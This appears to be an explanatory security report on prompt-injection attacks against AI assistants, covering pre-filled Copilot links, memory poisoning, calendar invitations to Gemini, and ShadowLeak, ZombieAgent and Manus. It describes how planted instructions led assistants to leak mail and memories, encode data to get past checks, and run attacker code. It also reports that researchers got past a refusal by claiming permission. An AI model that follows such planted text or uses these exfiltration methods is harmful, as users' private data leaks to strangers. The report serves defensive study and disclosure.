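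The consequences were much smaller, however. Cotypist cannot search a mailbox, send a message or open a web page for the user, and a suggestion becomes part of the text only when the user presses the Tab key. A password could still leak if someone accepted a suggestion containing it while writing an email and then sent it. Most people would probably notice a password, but a wrong date or amount in a plausible sentence would be easier to miss.

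Brave tested Tabstack, a cloud service from Mozilla that lets developers' AI agents use the web. When asked to summarise a page, the agent instead followed hidden text on it and submitted its conversation history through a form on the attacker's site. Mozilla confirmed a fix on 1 June 2026.

The two products differ in what they can do as well as where their models run, so the comparison can't show how much a local model helps by itself. Running the model locally keeps a user's text from the company that would otherwise process it. But Tabstack did more damage because it could act on the web, and a local assistant with the same control over a browser could presumably have submitted the same form.

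Brave reported the Cotypist problem on 1 June 2026, and the developers confirmed it the next day. Brave mentions no fix, and there are no known victims.

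## Links that open an assistant with the prompt already filled in

A pre-filled link puts a stranger's text in place of the user's own question, whereas in the attacks on Copilot so far, that text was part of an email or document. The prompt sits at the end of the chatbot's web address, and some versions send it as soon as the page opens. Microsoft (2026) gives the format of these links for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

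The feature has ordinary uses. Someone can share a good prompt as a link, and some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens a chatbot with a request to summarise the page. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, hovering over the button shows the whole prompt in the link's address.

The software around the model presents the text of a pre-filled link as the user's message, unlike text hidden in a web page, so the attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking a stranger's words for the user's. The link also supplies the question, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the victim to ask a suitable one, as EchoLeak required. If the victim is logged in, the prompt runs with access to whatever the assistant can open for that account.

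The attacker needs the user to click, but the link looks trustworthy. Phishing filters largely rate a link by the site it leads to, which here is the assistant's real site. People who check the domain before clicking would also find nothing wrong. The instruction comes after the domain, with spaces and punctuation turned into codes, and a phone may not show that part of the address.

### SearchLeak: from a Microsoft link to the mailbox

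In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis described a link to a Microsoft page that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and send what it found to an outsider. The attack, explained in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) and listed as CVE-2026-42824, used Copilot Enterprise Search, a version of Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. It combined three weaknesses and needed all of them to work.

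The search page accepted a query in its web address, where ordinary search words were meant to go. Copilot also followed instructions placed there, so a link could make it find an email and put the subject line in an image's web address.

The next weakness was in how Copilot displayed its answers. Microsoft's software wrapped each answer so that the browser would show any code in it as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. Because Copilot's answers appear piece by piece while the model is still writing, the browser processed the code and requested the picture before the wrapping was in place.

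Microsoft's Content Security Policy should still have blocked a request to the attacker's server. But its list of permitted addresses included Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. The researchers put the subject line into an address on their own server, and Bing sent it to them by requesting that address. EchoLeak had used a Teams service in the same way. Microsoft fixed that flaw in 2025 but evidently did not remove every such service from its lists.

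A victim might have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then an odd answer, too late to stop anything.

Taler lists the data within Copilot's reach:

- the subject lines and contents of emails, which may include login codes and password reset links
- calendar entries, with attendees, agendas and meeting notes
- files in SharePoint and OneDrive, such as salary records or acquisition plans, if the employee is allowed to open them

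The write-up shows only an email's subject line leaving the company. The longer list describes what Copilot could search, not what the researchers took. A subject line that contains a login code can still help an attacker, who would usually also need the password and would have to use the code before it expired.

### Whether SearchLeak was a "10 out of 10"

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 6.5 on the standard scale. Microsoft also labeled it "Critical", but that label comes from the company's separate scale and doesn't mean a score of ten. TechRadar nevertheless reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical", and Taler wrote of a maximum severity rating.

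The US National Vulnerability Database gave a third score, 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/09/2026* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, shows why its score differed from Microsoft's. The two agreed on seven of the eight factors behind the score, including a high loss of confidentiality, but differed on whether the victim had to do anything. Microsoft said yes, while NIST's analysts had not identified any action by the user.

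The victim had to click a link, so Microsoft's 6.5 fits the attack better. NIST's analysts may have had no way to know about the link. Microsoft's one-sentence public description didn't mention it, and Varonis published the details on 15 June, six days after the date of NIST's comparison.

### Reprompt, CoSnitch and CometJacking

SearchLeak was the second of three one-click attacks on Copilot that Varonis made public in 2026. The other two, described in Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026), targeted Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The security company LayerX had already published a similar attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, Gispan (2025) describes this attack, known as CometJacking.

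| Attack and date published | What the click started | Data in reach | Fix, and whether users had to act | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometJacking, October 2025 | A prompt that made Comet's assistant look in its memory and connected accounts | Emails, calendar entries, contacts | Unclear | None reported |
| Reprompt, January 2026 | A prompt that fetched further instructions from the attacker's server | Name, location, chat history, Copilot's memory | Fixed in January 2026; Varonis mentions nothing for users to install | Varonis doesn't say |
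| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A search of the victim's work data | Work emails, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Fixed by 4 June 2026; no action needed | None known |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | A prompt that could query connected accounts | Gmail, Google Drive, calendar, OneDrive, chat history, Copilot's memory | Fixed on 18 August 2026; no action needed | None known |

Connected accounts do the most to increase the data an attack can reach. Reprompt worked without connected accounts, and Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details from past chats. With Gmail connected, CoSnitch could reach whole emails. In one test, Copilot retrieved a message that contained a password.

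Closing the tab would not have helped in either case. Varonis found that both attacks continued after the victim had closed Copilot.

In its Reprompt post, Varonis describes a link that ran its prompt when opened. By the time of CoSnitch, the same kind of link only filled in the box, and the user had to press Enter, presumably because Microsoft had changed it. The CoSnitch researchers therefore first had to find a way to make the prompt run automatically. They asked Copilot why it could not and kept questioning its explanations. While explaining why this was impossible, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that could be added to the address. When the researchers added it, the prompt ran without anyone pressing Enter.

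Checks meant to keep private data from leaving also failed. Copilot would remove sensitive text from a web address before fetching it, but in the Reprompt tests it did so only for the first request. When the researchers had it fetch an address containing a secret phrase twice, Copilot removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second. Comet's check missed private data that its assistant had first converted into base64. This standard encoding turns data into a string of letters and digits, so an email no longer looks like one, but anyone can convert it back.

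Reprompt, CoSnitch and the Comet attack didn't need SearchLeak's detour through Bing. Copilot can open web pages for the user, so in Reprompt and CoSnitch it sent the data by visiting an address that contained it. Comet's assistant ran a short program that sent the data to the attacker's server. A strict list of permitted pictures would have stopped SearchLeak but not the other three.

Microsoft scored CoSnitch at 8.8, well above SearchLeak, because it also rated the possible damage to data and to the service as high. Varonis had shown that a web page could write to Copilot's memory, which may explain part of that rating. The US database had not analysed the flaw by early September, according to OpenCVE (2026), so 8.8 is Microsoft's own figure. Microsoft says it has fully fixed the service and users don't need to do anything, although an AI-generated note on the OpenCVE page recommends installing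 an update.

It is less clear whether CometJacking has been fixed. LayerX reported it on 27 August 2025, and Perplexity replied that it could see no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Valasys Media mentions a patch, but this is weak evidence that Perplexity fixed it.

The extent of the theft is also uncertain. Gispan says a test link copied all the messages in a connected email account, but elsewhere his examples are emails and appointments that the assistant had helped write or schedule. If only those were exposed, someone who rarely uses the assistant for email would lose much less.

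### Four attacks in eleven months

Varonis published its three Copilot attacks in January, June and August, but Microsoft learned of them in a different order. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Reprompt became public, and Microsoft took about eight months to fix it. So when Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January, it already knew of another way to start a prompt from a link.

The cases give good reason to doubt the design itself. In each, the software treated a stranger's text as the user's request and relied on later checks to prevent harm. Those checks failed in different ways, so fixing one did little to protect the next product or version. Varonis had said Reprompt did not affect business customers, and Taler writes that the team was surprised when a similar link worked in Enterprise Search.

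Requiring users to press Enter before any prefilled prompt runs would deal with the problem earlier. They would have to press one extra key, but they could read the prompt first, as Varonis advises. Some people would press Enter without reading a long prompt, particularly if it began with a harmless request, but an attacker could no longer rely on the click alone.

The number of reported cases is a poor measure of how common such flaws are, because a team that has found one knows where to look for another. Varonis kept looking at Copilot, and its three finds don't show that Copilot is less safe than ChatGPT or Claude. Comparing their safety would require running the same tests on all three. Varonis has also reported RovoBlast, a one-click attack on the AI assistant from workplace software maker Atlassian, so the problem is not confined to Microsoft and Perplexity.

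Varonis also sells data-security software, and its posts on Reprompt and CoSnitch end with offers of a demonstration and a risk assessment, so it has a reason to stress the danger. For instance, it says Reprompt could take unlimited amounts and types of data, but its demonstrations of the attack show only personal details and chat history being taken.

Microsoft fixed all three flaws, so their existence is not in doubt. Others besides Varonis also noticed the problem. Varonis credits the security company Tenable with earlier work on prompts in ChatGPT links, and LayerX with earlier work on prompts in Perplexity links. Microsoft's advisory on CoSnitch thanks two people besides the Varonis researcher, one of them a Microsoft employee, but doesn't specify what each found.

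Nobody has reported a victim of any of the four attacks. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of SearchLeak or CoSnitch, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* also mentions no active attacks using SearchLeak. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Varonis notes that when Copilot sends data out by opening a web address, the request looks like any other page request, so a company monitoring its network might not notice.

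Some companies already put pre-filled links to questionable use. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to Search Engine Journal. The companies wanted visitors' assistants to favour them in later recommendations, and were not trying to steal passwords or emails.

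## False memories planted through documents and links

The companies behind these buttons were trying to influence more than one answer, so their prompts included an instruction to save a note in the assistant's memory. Such a note can affect unrelated chats weeks after the user has closed the page it came from.

### How an assistant remembers

When an AI tool saves a memory, the software around the language model stores a short text and adds it to the context window of later chats. The model itself isn't retrained. If an employee tells Microsoft 365 Copilot that she likes bullet points, the model uses a tool to write a note, which the software stores in a hidden folder in her mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Unlock the power of personalization* (Bothra, 2025), a small "Memory updated" label then appears in the chat.

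Some assistants also build up memories that the user never asked for. ChatGPT learns from past conversations in the background, and iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a new version of this process in June. Microsoft is adding something similar to Copilot, and personalisation based on chat history should reach all users by late October, according to its customer notice *MC1158329* (2025), last updated on 1 September 2026. According to itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), Microsoft has also planned for Copilot to remember highlights from chats, meetings and emails, some of which will come from strangers.

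Many products search saved notes for those that seem relevant to the user's question. Willison, drawing on Rehberger's research, explains that ChatGPT instead adds a detailed summary of earlier chats to OpenAI's standing instructions. A false statement from a stranger's file could therefore end up beside OpenAI's instructions in a chat where the file is no longer there to check it against.

### A biography of Albert Einstein

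Bothra writes that Copilot saves something only when the user clearly intends it to. For example, it would remember a stated preference for programming in Python, but not a one-off request for Python code. In October 2025, the month her post appeared, Rehberger reported to Microsoft that a document could bypass this requirement.

In one demonstration on Embrace The Red, the document contained an instruction to save details about the user. Copilot recorded in its memory that the user was 102 years old, lived in "the Matrix" and preferred answers in Mandarin Chinese. In later chats it answered English questions in Mandarin. Rehberger could also make Copilot delete memories, which an attacker might do to remove real preferences or cover their tracks.

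Rehberger's next example was much harder to notice than an assistant suddenly switching to Mandarin. The user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein with an attacker's instruction in the middle and asked for a summary. Copilot wrote an ordinary-looking one and ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. When the user replied, Copilot saved the attacker's note, whether the reply was "yes" or "no".

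The note was an instruction worded as the user's preference. It made Copilot display passwords and codes in a web page preview. When the user pasted a secret into a new chat, the preview sent it to Rehberger's server through the same font gap he had used to steal emails.

This could go on until the user found and deleted the note. Deleting the chat in which Copilot had saved it would not have helped, because saved memories remain until the user removes them in the settings, according to Microsoft's documentation.

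Rehberger also planted memories in consumer Copilot through uploaded files. In another test, he used the Copilot built into the Edge browser, which had gained a tool for opening web pages. After the user asked for a summary and typed "yes", Copilot opened a web address on Rehberger's server, with everything it had remembered about the user included in the address. In an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, described in Columbia Journalism Review, 28% included information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive. Rehberger isn't sure that the planting flaw and the leak existed in consumer Copilot at the same time, so he doesn't claim that a stored instruction could have kept leaking data there.

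Microsoft reported the memory flaws in both products as fixed in December 2025. When Rehberger retried the Edge attack a few weeks before his 2026 talk, Copilot consistently blocked the file. He thinks Microsoft trained the model to resist such text and filtered more of it out of the input. That makes planting a memory harder but doesn't rule it out. The CoSnitch attack, which Microsoft fixed only in August 2026, could also write to consumer Copilot's memory. Filtering new files also wouldn't remove a false note that Copilot had already saved.

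### Why a "yes" can pass as permission

Rehberger calls the trick with the question "delayed tool invocation". He had found it two years earlier in Google's chatbot Gemini, which had a sensible protection against injected instructions. After reading outside text such as an email, Gemini would not open the user's mail or documents in its reply to the same message.

Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes getting past this with an email whose instruction applied to the user's next request. When the user asked about the email, Gemini only repeated the instruction in its answer. When the user asked something else, Gemini searched the user's Google Drive for a document about cats and brought its text into the chat.

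The protection failed because it covered only one turn. By the second turn, the newest message came from the user, so using the tool looked like a response to the user's wishes. But the model works from the whole conversation, which still contained the attacker's condition. In the memory attacks, that condition led the model to treat any reply as "save this", even when the user was only saying that a summary had been helpful. Rehberger says that in Copilot, the delay mainly helped the attack get around the model's trained caution and work more reliably.

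Rehberger used the same method to plant memories in Gemini, as described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini offered to tell the user more about Einstein. When the user answered "yes", it stored several things, including that the user thought the earth was flat. A careful reader could have caught this attack, because the summary showed the triggering condition and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, but Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant. His post mentions no fix.

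Rehberger proposes a stricter check, in which every sensitive action needs the user's confirmation once outside text has entered the conversation. People who work with documents all day would see a lot of these requests.

### On by default, with no audit log

Copilot's memory is on by default in companies that use Microsoft 365. Administrators can turn it off for everyone or for particular employees, and can search for and delete saved memories, but they can't restrict what kind of information Copilot saves. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Rehberger checked on 13 April 2026, memory actions create no entries in the audit log of Purview, the company's compliance software. An employer who found a strange memory would therefore struggle to tell when it appeared and which file or chat had caused it.

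Microsoft has since announced a partial remedy, a feature that would preserve earlier versions of memories for security investigations. Microsoft's *RM569612* (2026), a roadmap entry of 21 August, lists the feature as in development, with release planned for September. It would help an investigator see how a memory had changed, though Microsoft doesn't promise in the entry to record what prompted the change. In its 1 September notice about chat history, Microsoft says that administrators' controls are staying the same. Neither announcement changes the default.

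### Companies that ask to be remembered

The "Summarize with AI" buttons reach an assistant's memory through a link, without a poisoned file. In a study published on 10 February 2026, Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to write to an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. All 31 were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

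Companies typically prompted the assistant to summarize their article and then remember the company as a trusted source. In the most aggressive prompts, they tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising. Website owners don't have to write any of this themselves, because free tools supply the code for the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft doesn't say how many of these attempts to plant memories succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. The post shows a saved memory that lists a fictional website as a trusted source. Its examples of harm are also fictional, such as a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency after biased advice. The study is good evidence that companies are trying to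 influence assistants this way, but it doesn't show how many people clicked or whether anyone got worse advice because of it. The count also leaves out buttons whose links didn't appear in the email Microsoft examined.

Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This should work well against the buttons, since a memory praising an unfamiliar company is easy to notice. It works less well against a memory that resembles something the user might have said.

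### From a stored note to a changed answer

A false memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, brings it into a later chat and relies on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and made 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, at least on the 200 pairings meant to change what an assistant does, where the attack succeeded 15 times.

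The researchers also estimated how often all three steps would succeed in a set-up where a separate program manages the memory. In conversation tests, the assistants behaved as the attacker wanted in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. The attack was strong because one AI system refined the wording while another criticised its failures. The researchers ran it on their own set-ups, which imitated commercial assistants where possible but may have lacked some of the real products' filters.

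Filters find false memories particularly hard to catch because a false statement doesn't need to contain a command. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), researchers added 360 invented facts to a memory store, amounting to 1.2% of its entries. A screening program that caught about 83% of indirect injections in another test rejected none of them. The assistant's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. The drop was steep partly because the researchers had written three false entries for each question. They also put the entries into the store themselves, so the test doesn't show how easily a stranger could do so.

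Attackers don't yet seem to use the technique widely. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, says the demonstrations so far have come mainly from researchers.

### Saving a memory or suggesting one

Memory is useful enough that few people would want to lose it. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Two Microsoft 365 Copilot Changes That Just Make Sense* (2026), a regular user describes having Copilot remember to keep answers short and to cite Microsoft's own pages on questions about Microsoft technology. OpenAI's *Dreaming* makes the broader case that a new conversation can start from what the user has already explained about their projects and preferences.

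Rehberger's proposal would keep most of this. He thinks an assistant can save a memory right away if the user's original message clearly asked for it, but should otherwise suggest the memory and wait for approval. Copilot could still immediately save a user's preference for short answers, because the user explicitly asked for that.

Automatic memory is convenient because the user doesn't have to think about it, and approval requests would make it less so. If ChatGPT asked about every detail it drew from years of chats, many people would approve everything without reading it or turn the feature off.

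The security company Forcepoint has suggested a compromise, described in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The assistant would record where each memory came from and give it a risk score. It would ask the user about any new memory that contradicted an old one, and it would give extra scrutiny to notes about payments or bank details, whatever their source. The assistant could then save a preference for bullet points without asking, but it would check with the user before saving a new company travel agency from a web page if it already had a different one on file.

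If the assistant asks in the chat for permission to save a note and accepts a typed "yes", an attacker can have it ask something harmless instead, as Rehberger did with the Einstein biography. It would be safer for the software to show the exact note in a separate box and save it only when the user presses a button there.

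## Chatbots connected to mail, calendars and home devices

The memory attacks altered an assistant's saved notes. Once a user connects a chatbot to other accounts, planted text can also make the chatbot delete an appointment, search a mailbox or switch on the heating.

### What a connector allows

A connector takes only a few clicks to set up, but it can grant several powers at once. Reading access lets the chatbot search a mailbox and use what it finds in an answer. Writing access lets it draft a reply or add an appointment, and some connectors also let it delete items or send messages. Sending is the most obvious risk, because the user usually can't take a message back. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, warns against letting Claude send emails without the user's approval. But reading access can be enough to steal data if the chatbot can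 also open web pages.

Mail and calendars are unusually exposed because anyone who knows a user's email address can send them a message or a meeting invitation. Google Calendar often adds an invitation to the schedule as soon as it arrives, as Captain (2026) explains in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*. A planted instruction can therefore get into the calendar even if the user never answers the invitation email.

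Users can change this in Google Calendar's web settings, under "Add invitations to my calendar", so that an invitation appears only after they respond to it. Another option automatically adds invitations only from known senders, but Google warns that it may reveal to other senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Neither option helps much against a colleague, a former friend or a spouse whose invitation the user would accept.

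### From a meeting invitation to the boiler

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested what an attacker could do to a Google Gemini user by sending an invitation. They attacked the web version, the phone app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices.

Gemini uses a main model that plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and phone functions. Google had allowed only the main model to start an agent and had blocked agents from accessing each other's context. But each agent passed its results back to the main model, so text from a calendar entry could still influence what happened next.

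In the boiler test, the attacker's instruction was in the title of a meeting invitation. The user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and the calendar agent returned the titles, including the planted one. The instruction took effect only when the user next said something like "thanks". When the user did, the main model called the home agent, which switched on the boiler. Rehberger had used the same delay to plant memories.

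Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios:

| Risk rating | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom; opening the windows at home; leaking emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Leaking the titles of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; switching on the boiler; switching lights on or off; finding the user's location |
| Medium | Advertising; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the phone |
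| Low | False information saved in Gemini's memory |

The researchers say they filmed all 14 attacks, but the paper describes tests of only 11. Of the other three, it relies on Rehberger's earlier work for false memories and presents phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks that had worked. The tests leaked only the titles of six meetings and the subject line of one email. The attacks that opened Zoom or the web browser worked only on Android, where Gemini could start other apps.

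The ratings combine likelihood with impact. Likelihood is the average of six scores for factors such as the equipment and skill an attacker needs and what the victim has to do. Nearly every attack scored "very likely" because it required only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation. "Very likely" therefore means that an attack is easy to attempt, since none of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted text. The paper gives no success rate.

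Nassi and colleagues rate each threat's impact by the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. They rate opening the windows as critical because someone could then photograph the resident, and they rate the danger of burglary one level lower. Most homes don't have windows that Gemini can open, so this risk applies to few people. They say that 73% of the threats are high to critical, but the figure from their list is 10 out of 14, or 71%.

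### Google's fixes and what came after them

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to address them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, describes the resulting protections. Classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and text added around this content instructs the model to keep to the user's task. Gemini also removes suspicious links, doesn't load external images, and may ask the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting a calendar event.

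In a statement printed in the paper, Google says the confirmations also cover device control and actions that cross between applications. It reports that the defences held when it reran the original attacks with many variations, but gives no figures. Google also calls the techniques "theoretical", although researchers had carried out the attacks on the working product.

Asking the user for confirmation is a good defense against attacks like the one on the boiler. A user who asks about meetings and then sees a question about the boiler will probably notice that something is wrong, however well the attacker has worded the invitation. But this protects only the actions that Gemini asks the user to confirm.

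In January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack that used a less alarming action, creating a calendar event. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the instruction was in the description of an invitation and resembled an ordinary user request. When the victim asked something like "Am I free on Saturday?", Gemini summarised the victim's private meetings, put the summary into a new calendar event, and then answered that the time was free. Android Authority notes that the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the 2025 study.

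The data leaked through the calendar itself, so rules about links and pictures could not have stopped it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in many companies, the attacker could open the new event and read it. People with ordinary personal calendars may have been less exposed, because outsiders can't normally read the entries. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

The security company SafeBreach, where one of the invitation study's researchers works, found a way around the confirmations. A specially written message, sent through WhatsApp or as a text, reached Gemini through the phone's notifications. The victim said yes to a question that seemed harmless, and Gemini treated the answer as consent to a different action. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) lists control of home devices and changed phone numbers in the contact list among the possible results. Changed numbers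 could help a fraudster, because a call to a familiar name would go to the wrong person.

SafeBreach told Google about this attack in August 2025, and Google had reduced the risk with better classifiers by mid-November. News of the attack came out more than six months later, in June 2026, in reports such as *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) and *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp* (Caswell, 2026). Both headlines suggest a current danger.

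Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower, because an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of powerful computers and months of work. They did not test this. Their defences were also stricter than those Google describes, so the later attacks don't disprove the estimate. Still, Miggo's attack needed only an invitation in plain language. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Gemini in Chrome was also vulnerable to emails and invitations in tests from August 2026.

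### ShadowLeak: data sent from OpenAI's servers

The calendar attack on Gemini left a new event that the victim could have found, but a 2025 attack on ChatGPT left nothing on the victim's device. *ShadowLeak*, by Radware, a company that sells network and AI security, describes how an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send private data to an outsider. Deep Research reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it reads their own mail too.

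The attacker's email looked like a message about a company restructuring, and its instructions could be invisible to the victim. The victim asked Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It took the employee's name and address from the genuine email, put them in a web address belonging to the attacker, and opened it.

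In the Bing Chat and EchoLeak attacks, the victim's browser sent the data out when it loaded a picture. Deep Research sent the data from OpenAI's servers, using its own tool for opening web pages, so the victim's computer never made a connection that its browser or an employer's network monitoring could have blocked or recorded. The attack also didn't require ChatGPT to display a picture or link. OpenAI had limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could load pictures, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

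Radware says the user saw no sign of the leak. But ChatGPT exposed parts of the agent's reasoning, which Radware's researchers studied to improve the attack. A user who watched that reasoning closely might have noticed something, though few people would watch it for half an hour.

The agent refused the Radware researchers' first direct requests to send personal details and treated the attacker's address as suspicious. The researchers got further by claiming that the agent had permission and telling it to keep trying. Finally, they had it encode the details before sending them, a method that also got data past a check in Perplexity's Comet. Radware reports that this version worked in every repeated test but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

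According to Radware's own account of the data theft attack on ChatGPT, the victim first had to connect Gmail and then ask for research on their emails, although SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* says the attack needed no user interaction.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware believes the method would have worked with other connectors, such as Google Drive, Outlook and Teams, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

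### A fix that lasted less than two months

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add a name or a password to the end of one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got around this. The attacker's email supplied a separate address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses one after another, without changing any of them.

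Babo reported this on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the first fix. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Connectors became generally available that month after a test phase, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

ZombieAgent also combined connectors with memory. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat once it had used a connector, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then a connector. A file that the victim shared with ChatGPT could plant an instruction in memory to read a particular email from the attacker before every answer. The attacker could then keep receiving data from later chats, and could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email. In a test that involved no data theft, Radware altered a medical history stored in memory, and ChatGPT gave harmful advice as a result.

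Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which could then mail the same attack to each address. Nassi and colleagues had described this kind of worm only as a possibility. The worm could spread only through recipients who also use ChatGPT with a connected mailbox, which would slow it.

Attackers can still use pictures to extract data, an older method. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a flaw in Superhuman, a mail program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial and medical information. Superhuman allowed pictures from a Google address that also hosts online forms, so the attacker's form could store the data contained in a picture request. Superhuman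 has fixed the flaw.

### Manus: the warning came too late

Manus is an AI agent that can run programs on its own servers to complete a task. The security company Salt Labs connected it to Gmail and sent it an email with a hidden instruction. Manus warned the user that the instruction was malicious. But according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (October 2026), the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it.

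They therefore disguised the next instruction so that the mechanism would not detect it in time. Manus unpacked the text and ran it as code on its server. It warned the user only after the code had run.

The code was a simple, harmless statement, and Salt Labs did not show that it could take emails or reach the user's other accounts. The danger is that code from a stranger's email ran inside the agent's working environment. The harm a real attacker could do would depend on what else that environment could reach, which TechRadar doesn't describe. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it no longer works.

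An earlier test of Manus had a more serious result. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how a planted instruction led the agent to open its internal code editor to the internet and give the attacker the address and password. Manus had a tool for making such a connection public and could use it without anyone's approval.

### What the user did and whether the assistant asked

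| Case | What the user had to do | Whether the assistant asked before acting | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations, Gemini | Ask about meetings, then usually say "thanks" | No; Google later added more confirmations | Before publication in August 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | Connect Gmail and ask for research on emails | No | Early August 2025 |
| Salt Labs' test, Manus | Connect Gmail and have Manus process an email | No; it warned the user afterwards | Before publication in October 2026 |

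All three attacks began with an ordinary request, so advice to avoid suspicious links would not have helped. None of the three reports describes a real victim.

A request for confirmation would have been more useful in some of these cases than in others. Anyone can answer "Open the windows?" But Deep Research may open many pages for one report, and few users would check every address, especially if ZombieAgent's method had split the data among dozens of them. With Manus, the user would have had to judge disguised code. OpenAI and Manus therefore need limits that don't depend on the user's judgement, such as preventing code that arrives in an email from reaching the user's accounts.

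Outgoing emails are easier to check. If the chatbot shows the finished message and its recipient before sending it, the user can see if a reply meant for a colleague is going to a stranger or contains somebody's bank details.

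## Browser assistants that act in logged-in accounts

A connected chatbot can use only the accounts its user has linked to it, but a browser assistant that clicks and types can use any website where the user is already logged in. In August 2026 researchers showed that a user's request to sign up for a newsletter could end with phishing messages being sent to everyone in a WhatsApp contact list.

Some browser assistants only read the open page, so a planted instruction can distort the answer, as in ChatGPhish. Others open tabs, fill in forms and press buttons, and many products offer both modes. OpenAI made its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, available to free users at launch in October 2025 but limited agent mode, which clicks and types, to paying customers. Two people with the same browser could therefore have very different exposure.

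### The rule that keeps websites apart

When someone logs in to a bank or mail site, the site usually has the browser store a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later requests. A browser may hold dozens of these logins at once. This is reasonably safe because of the same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops code on one website's page from reading another website's page. For example, a dubious site in one tab can't read a mailbox open in another.

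The policy restricts web pages but not the user, who can read an account number in one tab and type it into another. A browser assistant can do the same. A malicious page still can't open the user's mailbox, but it can contain an instruction for the assistant to open it, read a message and type the contents into a form on the malicious page. If the assistant follows the instruction, the data moves from one site to the other without violating the policy.

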